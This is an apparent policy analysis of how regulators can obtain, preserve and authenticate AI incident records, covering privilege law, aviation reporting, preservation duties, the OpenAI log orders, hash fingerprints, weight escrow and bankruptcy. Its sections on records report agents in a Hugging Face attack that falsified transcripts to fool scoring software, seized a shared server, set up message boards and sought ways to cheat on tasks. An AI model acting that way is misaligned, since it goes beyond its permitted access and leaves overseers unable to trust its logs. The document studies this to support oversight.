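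The act has kept records from a regulator. The Illinois department that licenses pharmacists subpoenaed Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, for reports of medication errors involving certain pharmacists. Walgreens had prepared the reports for its patient safety organisation. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court held that the act protected the reports, so the department could not use them to decide whether the pharmacists were fit to practise.

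Other courts have refused to let hospitals use the federal act to withhold legally required records. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a patient had died after spinal surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital, and her estate wanted a report that a surgical nurse had entered into the hospital's safety system that day. State rules required hospitals to produce incident reports. Kentucky's highest court held that the federal act did not protect information normally found in such a report, and told the trial judge to separate that information from the rest in private. Two years later, the same court narrowed the ruling, holding that a judge has no reason to search a hospital's safety system if the hospital has met its state duties with other records.

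In *Charles v. Southern Baptist* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ordered access to some reports that a hospital had withheld after a patient suffered severe brain damage there. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of "adverse medical incidents", but the hospital withheld these because it had placed them in its safety system. The court reasoned that state law already required the hospital to create or keep them, so the hospital had not prepared them solely for the patient safety organisation. Federal guidance from 2016 takes a similar view of records that a provider needs to meet an outside legal obligation.

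Under these rulings, the act protects less where other laws require more reporting. In a state that requires detailed incident reports, it protects mainly analysis beyond what those reports must contain. American AI laws require few such reports, so a similar act for AI developers would protect a great deal. In the invented case, the regulator could still get the weights, the test logs and the original alerts. It could lose access to the forensic report and the engineers' explanation of what went wrong if the developer had prepared them for the outside safety body, even without involving a lawyer.

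### Aviation: limits on use

Aviation relies more on limiting what the regulator may do with a report. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks before, but their warning had not reached pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports as a neutral party in 1976.

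NASA removes identifying details from safety reports before it shares what it has learned. FAA rules bar the agency from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the reporting scheme excludes. The FAA can still pursue a violation it learns of from another source, but it will usually waive the penalty if the pilot acted inadvertently and reported to NASA within ten days. The FAA keeps its access to the underlying radar data and radio recordings.

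Removing names would achieve less in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, so a useful account of an incident would often reveal whose model was involved. A limit on how records are used would be easier to copy. After an accident, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board take the cockpit voice recording itself, but FAA rules bar the FAA from using it to fine crew members or suspend their licences. An AI safety investigator could receive complete logs under a similar restriction, provided that the consumer-protection agency could still separately seek them from the developer.

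Airlines also run reporting programmes in which FAA staff help review employees' reports. Congress has restricted what the FAA may release from these programmes, but courts disagree about whether people suing an airline can get the reports. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida protected American Airlines' reports in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky found that Congress had not made similar reports privileged, and ordered Comair to produce them after a crash in Lexington. An AI company that joins a confidential reporting scheme should therefore check whether the law only restricts what the agency may release or also protects the reports in court.

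### No general privilege for self-criticism

Companies have asked judges to protect their internal reviews under a "self-critical analysis" privilege when no statute does so. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. He thought doctors would not criticise colleagues frankly if plaintiffs could read what they said.

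Most federal courts have since refused to extend the idea into a general privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit ordered disclosure, reasoning that fear of disclosure rarely stops companies from conducting routine safety reviews, because the reviews prevent expensive accidents. This reasoning applies well to the tests an AI developer needs to release a product, but less well to a candid report after an incident. *Dowling* dealt only with reviews conducted before an accident.

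Judges have other reasons to be cautious about a privilege for self-critical reviews. The Supreme Court is wary of new privileges because they keep relevant evidence out of court, and it refused to create one for the University of Pennsylvania's tenure reviews. Congress has also protected particular kinds of review, such as patient safety reports, which suggests that it prefers to decide itself which reviews to protect. In *FTC v. TRW, Inc.* (1980), a credit-reporting company tried to withhold a study of its own system from the FTC. The D.C. Circuit enforced the subpoena and noted that courts had consistently rejected this privilege when a government agency wanted the documents. An AI developer is therefore unlikely to keep a safety review from the FTC by calling it "self-critical."

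### Does shielding produce more reports?

The largest recorded increase in reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, kept reports confidential and protected controllers who reported their own mistakes from punishment. The air traffic service received about 980 reports in the year after the law, up from 15 in the year before it. The change is too large to dismiss, but it is a before-and-after count at one organisation with no comparison group. The law also introduced penalties for failing to report, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection.

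*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) is a better-designed statistical study of American factories and other sites that could report their own environmental violations in return for lighter penalties. Sites were more likely to report if state law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action. The study could not rule out every other difference between sites that might explain these results. It is more relevant to AI developers than studies of pilots or nurses because it concerns companies reporting to a regulator. The results also suggest that protection works alongside enforcement rather than replacing it.

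Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. In 2012 the health department's inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with the harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' records. The reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events. Staff had not thought most of the missed events were reportable, a problem confidentiality cannot fix. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 773 doctors and nurses in six South Australian hospitals about why they did not report incidents. About 60% named the lack of feedback as a barrier.

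There is no good before-and-after study of the patient safety act itself. In a 2019 survey by the inspector general, 59% of American general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped to prevent harm. The survey shows that many hospitals like the programme, but not how many reports they would have made without the legal protection, and satisfied participants may overestimate the benefits.

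Compulsory reporting can also produce a large number of reports. EU financial companies reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), or 0.18 per company covered, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. The count does not show how many incidents went unreported, so it does not prove that reporting duties work better than shields. But supervisors received those reports without giving up access to the records behind them.

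The case for shielding is strongest for voluntary statements. An engineer who dismissed an alert may explain her reasoning more honestly if the regulator cannot use the explanation to punish her. Shielding isn't needed to produce the alert itself, because monitoring software creates it whether or not anyone feels safe. None of these studies gives a regulator a reason to accept less access to raw logs in exchange for more reports.

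## How are escrowed weights and logs preserved, tested and proved authentic?

Raw records help a regulator only if they still exist, nobody has altered them and somebody can use them. In the Hugging Face case, replacing a server erased some of the agents' messages, and agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Outside reviewers could not run the main model because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access to it.

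### Altered and erased records

METR found that agents had falsified roughly 7% of transcripts, at least 96 in all, so that in places they show something other than what the agent did. The changes METR found were obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were trying to fool scoring software, which they wrongly assumed would read their transcripts, and METR saw no reasoning about deceiving people.

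The 7% is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry. The share of entries that are false must be far smaller, because most transcripts were extremely long. The finding means that a transcript can be wrong even when a company hands over exactly what its systems recorded. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI's staff changed anything. METR expects the true share of transcripts to be somewhat above 7%, because its AI analysts missed some cases, and it could not rule out subtler falsifications.

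A regulator can check transcripts against records kept elsewhere. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack partly because it found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server during their own inquiry.

The erased messages were on a server that supplied the agents with software and that the agents had turned into a message board. On July 6, after agents had taken control of the server, OpenAI switched to a fresh installation. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the switch and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps between June 26 and July 6. Nothing suggests that OpenAI switched installations to hide the messages, and they may still be recoverable because OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage on July 5.

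If a regulator is told that the messages are gone, it should therefore ask for that storage. In its technical report, OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts it retained to assist its outside lawyers. That could support a claim of privilege over CrowdStrike's analysis, but not over the storage.

The agents later built another message board, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. By then agents had gained enough control of the server to edit or delete messages. METR thinks they probably did not do so but could not rule it out. An automatic daily copy, sent to a system the agents could not reach, would have made it much easier to determine whether messages had been edited or deleted.

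Stopping an attack can destroy evidence of it. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected systems. But for files that the agents had left on another company's platform, it used a process meant to preserve them as well as remove them.

### The duty to preserve

In the United States, a party must keep relevant evidence once it is involved in a lawsuit or can reasonably foresee one. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a judge may do if the party loses electronic evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a guide in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that the rule creates no new duty to preserve. The rule applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps and nothing can restore or replace what it lost.

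If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing files. The harshest penalties require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. They include telling jurors they may assume the files were unfavourable and deciding the whole case against the party.

The rule is of limited help to regulators because it covers only parties to a federal lawsuit. An agency that is still investigating can't use it unless the dispute reaches court, and an evaluator that nobody has sued faces no penalty under it. An evaluator's copy can also protect a developer that deliberately deleted its own logs, since evidence that survives elsewhere is not "lost". A judge could still punish the developer under other powers, for example if it had disobeyed a court order.

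The guide also reports that courts have penalised parties who stopped paying a storage company, which then deleted their data. A developer that let its escrow account lapse during a lawsuit could be penalised in the same way.

Under section 1519 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone, including a custodian, who knowingly destroys, alters or conceals a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1519* shows that the section also covers acts in "contemplation" of an investigation that has not started. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, says obstruction need not be the defendant's main motive but must be a substantial one. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant destroyed, altered, concealed or falsified something. In one case, the court upheld an acquittal because prosecutors had not shown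 that a man who meant to delete emails had succeeded.

These rules can conflict with an evaluator's contract. Suppose the contract requires the evaluator to delete a developer's logs 30 days after delivering its report. Deleting them on schedule is routine if nobody expects an inquiry, but it looks much more suspicious if the evaluator has just read that the FTC is investigating the model, especially if the developer has sent a reminder about the clause. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent to obstruct, and an evaluator that merely followed its contract would have a reasonable defence.

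A third party normally has no duty to preserve evidence for other people's disputes until it receives a legal demand. An evaluator whose contract requires it to delete logs could therefore breach the contract by keeping them, but deleting them could look suspicious. It could ask the developer to agree in writing to suspend the deletion clause, and if the developer refused, investigators would have reason to wonder why. The agency can also remove most of the doubt about whether to keep the logs by sending a demand early. The FTC's standard instructions tell recipients of a civil investigative demand to suspend routine deletion.

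### The OpenAI log orders

American courts can override promises to delete data, as happened to OpenAI in a copyright case. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company over its use of their articles, and wanted records of ChatGPT's answers. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

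In *Order*, Wang (2025) wrote that by May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without an order. She therefore directed it to keep and set aside, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order made it disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations.

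Wang would not reconsider the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein also refused in June. Stein thought it fair to infer that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The court had relaxed the order by October 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

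An evaluator under a similar order would have a strong defense if it were accused of breaking a deletion clause. But OpenAI was the defendant, and a judge might hesitate to put such a burden on a small nonprofit that nobody had sued.

Preserving logs doesn't entitle anyone to see them, and the parties argued over how many OpenAI had to produce. The publishers first wanted 1.4 billion, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and later 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her decision on January 5, 2026.

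*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) sets out the court's reasons. Chats that reproduced none of the publishers' articles could still show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with news sites, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy. He added that users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, unlike people whose phones investigators tap.

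An AI regulator could make a similar argument for seeing uneventful test logs, because it cannot work out how often a model misbehaves from records of misbehaviour alone.

The sample left out temporary, deleted and enterprise chats, according to Anderson Kill, so it apparently contained none of the deleted chats that Wang's order had saved. The publishers later told the court that OpenAI had replaced millions of the selected chats with others, seemingly because it had deleted the originals. According to MediaPost, they also accused OpenAI of redacting too much, including the addresses of their own articles.

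In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of misdescribing how well it could search its data. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). If OpenAI had given the plaintiffs a digital fingerprint of each selected chat the day the sample was drawn, they could have detected any replaced chat without first reading the chats.

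### How a fingerprint works

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters for a file of any size. Suppose an evaluator's log of one test contains a single character, which is 1 if the model broke out of its test environment and 0 if it did not. The evaluator deposits a log containing a 1, and somebody later changes the 1 to a 0.

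| | Contents of the log | First 16 characters of its SHA-256 fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| At deposit | 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |
| After the change | 0 | 5feceb66ffc86f38 |

Anyone who has the original fingerprint can run the same software on the later file and compare the two fingerprints. A mismatch shows that the file changed, but not who changed it or how. Changing one character in a million-line log would produce a completely different fingerprint. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

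The check fails if the person who can alter the log also controls the only record of its fingerprint, because she can replace both. The evaluator could prevent this by sending the fingerprint to the regulator on the day of the deposit. For a long log, that would reveal practically nothing about the contents. (The one-character log is an exception, since anyone could try both possibilities.)

A matching fingerprint shows that a log has not changed since the fingerprint was taken, but not that the log was true or complete before then. A fingerprint taken of a falsified transcript will still match, as would one taken of the incomplete first set of transcripts that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood. Removing users' names or converting a file to another format also changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty. A custodian should therefore keep the untouched original and fingerprint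 any edited copy separately.

Two provisions of the Federal Rules of Evidence let a party use a written certificate to prove that electronic evidence is authentic, so a technician usually doesn't have to testify. Rule 902(14) covers copied data. A qualified person certifies that she has checked the copy, normally by comparing its hash with the original's. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and the certificate must show that the system produces accurate results. The party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a fair chance to challenge either certificate.

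In the invented case, the evaluator's technician could easily certify under Rule 902(14) that the regulator's copy matches the deposited log. Certifying under Rule 902(13) that the system accurately recorded the agents' actions would be harder if the agents could have tampered with it, as METR found in the Hugging Face case. Both certificates concern only authenticity, so the developer could still object to the log on other grounds, such as hearsay, or argue that its contents are wrong.

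### What it takes to run the model again

Weights are easy to store. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about two hours and 13 minutes. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete a model involved in an incident, although keeping every checkpoint from its training could take much more space.

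Running the model is more demanding. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need 13 chips, and the model needs further memory to work. The regulator also needs the software that runs the model and the settings it used at the time. To reproduce an incident, it may have to rebuild much of the surroundings as well. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack shows how many of them can matter:

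| What the regulator needs | Its part in the attack |
|---|---|
| The tasks and how the test scored them | Some tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat |
| The instructions | They restricted how agents could solve a task, and agents worked hard to get around this |
| The safety filters and their settings | OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking |
| Tools and network connections | Agents shared a server and used it to exchange messages |
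| The other agents | About 1,200 used the main message board, and some gave others assignments |
| The limits on each run | Many agents ran for several days |

A regulator that ran one copy of the model on one task would probably see nothing like the attack. Even under the right conditions, a model can respond differently to the same prompt because its software usually picks words partly at random. A single failure to reproduce an action is therefore weak evidence that the log is false, and investigators should repeat a test many times and measure how often the behaviour appears.

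*What is AI escrow?*, a page advertising Codekeeper's commercial escrow service, warns that a deposit can pass a check on its files and still not work. It recommends depositing prompts, tool definitions and configurations along with the weights. At Codekeeper's highest level of verification, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment. A regulator that expects to rely on a deposit would want someone to do this before an incident.

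The regulator can either take a copy of the weights or test the model inside the custodian's secure system. If it has a copy, it can run any test without the custodian watching and return to the model years later. But it must pay for suitable machines and specialists, and guard the copy against theft.

Testing inside the custodian's system avoids moving the weights, and the system may already have much of the necessary software. But investigators have to trust that it is running the right model. They can reduce the risk of testing the wrong one by checking the weights' fingerprint at the start of each session, preferably with their own software. The custodian may also learn what the investigators are looking for, and addressing that requires rules about logging, like those the EU's AI Office can impose on developers.

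For most inquiries, testing the weights inside the custodian's system seems better than copying them, provided the custodian has to keep them until the inquiry ends. A copy is worth the added risk if the custodian may close or has obstructed earlier tests.

The regulator may also need encryption keys. After the attack, OpenAI moved the main model and related checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. That is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model while keeping it for investigators, but they could not use the files without the new keys.

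### When does escrow release the weights?

A typical AI escrow agreement protects a customer whose business depends on a model. The standard reasons for release listed by Codekeeper are insolvency, the end of operations, a serious breach of contract, failure to maintain the system and certain changes of ownership. Codekeeper suggests that customers also negotiate for release if the developer withdraws a model, raises prices sharply or lets performance decline. None of these conditions mentions a regulator or a safety incident.

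The procedure is also unsuitable for an investigation. When a customer asks for release, the escrow agent notifies the developer, who then has time to dispute the request. A customer that receives the material may use it only to keep its own system running. A regulator not named in the agreement can't trigger a release, but it can serve a demand on the escrow agent, as on any other custodian. Naming the regulator, as North Carolina's voting-machine law names state officials, would mainly save time and avoid a dispute over confidentiality.

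Codekeeper updates its deposits daily to match the system in use. This gives customers the latest version, but an investigator needs the version that caused the incident. Codekeeper's list of materials includes version histories, so older versions may survive. An agreement meant to preserve evidence should require the agent to keep older versions for a set period and to suspend their deletion after an incident.

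### If the developer goes bankrupt

A bankrupt developer may lose the engineers who understand its records and stop paying for the servers that hold them. Section 1519 makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a bankruptcy case, but it does not provide funding to store them.

When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay halts most lawsuits against it and most attempts to take its property. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for government bodies enforcing their police or regulatory powers. The FTC could therefore normally continue investigating the developer and demanding its records, though it would have to join the other creditors to collect any money. The stay would usually not cover a demand to an evaluator for its own notes, because the evaluator is not the bankrupt company.

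When a company goes bankrupt, the trustee who takes it over can often reject its unfinished contracts, including licences to use its technology. Section 365(n) lets a customer that holds a licence to intellectual property keep its existing rights, including those under a related escrow agreement, if it continues to pay. The trustee then cannot stop the customer from getting the deposited material from the escrow agent. This protection matters because insolvency is a standard condition for releasing a deposit, and courts often refuse to enforce terms that take effect only because a company has filed for bankruptcy.

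A regulator holds no licence, so section 365(n) does not help it. An evaluator might qualify if its testing contract counts as a licence to use the weights, but it would keep only the rights in that contract, and would still have to delete the weights when testing ended if the contract required it. The trustee could sell the weights to another company, perhaps one abroad, so a regulator that still needed them should ask the bankruptcy court to make preservation a condition of the sale.

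Bankruptcy could also give the regulator access to the legal memo in the invented case. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the futures regulator wanted testimony from a bankrupt broker's former lawyer, and the broker's trustee had waived attorney-client privilege. The Supreme Court held that the trustee could do so, even for conversations from before the bankruptcy. A trustee running the developer could likewise give the memo to the regulator, even if the executives who had asked for it objected. If those executives stayed in charge while the company reorganised, they would normally still decide whether to waive privilege.
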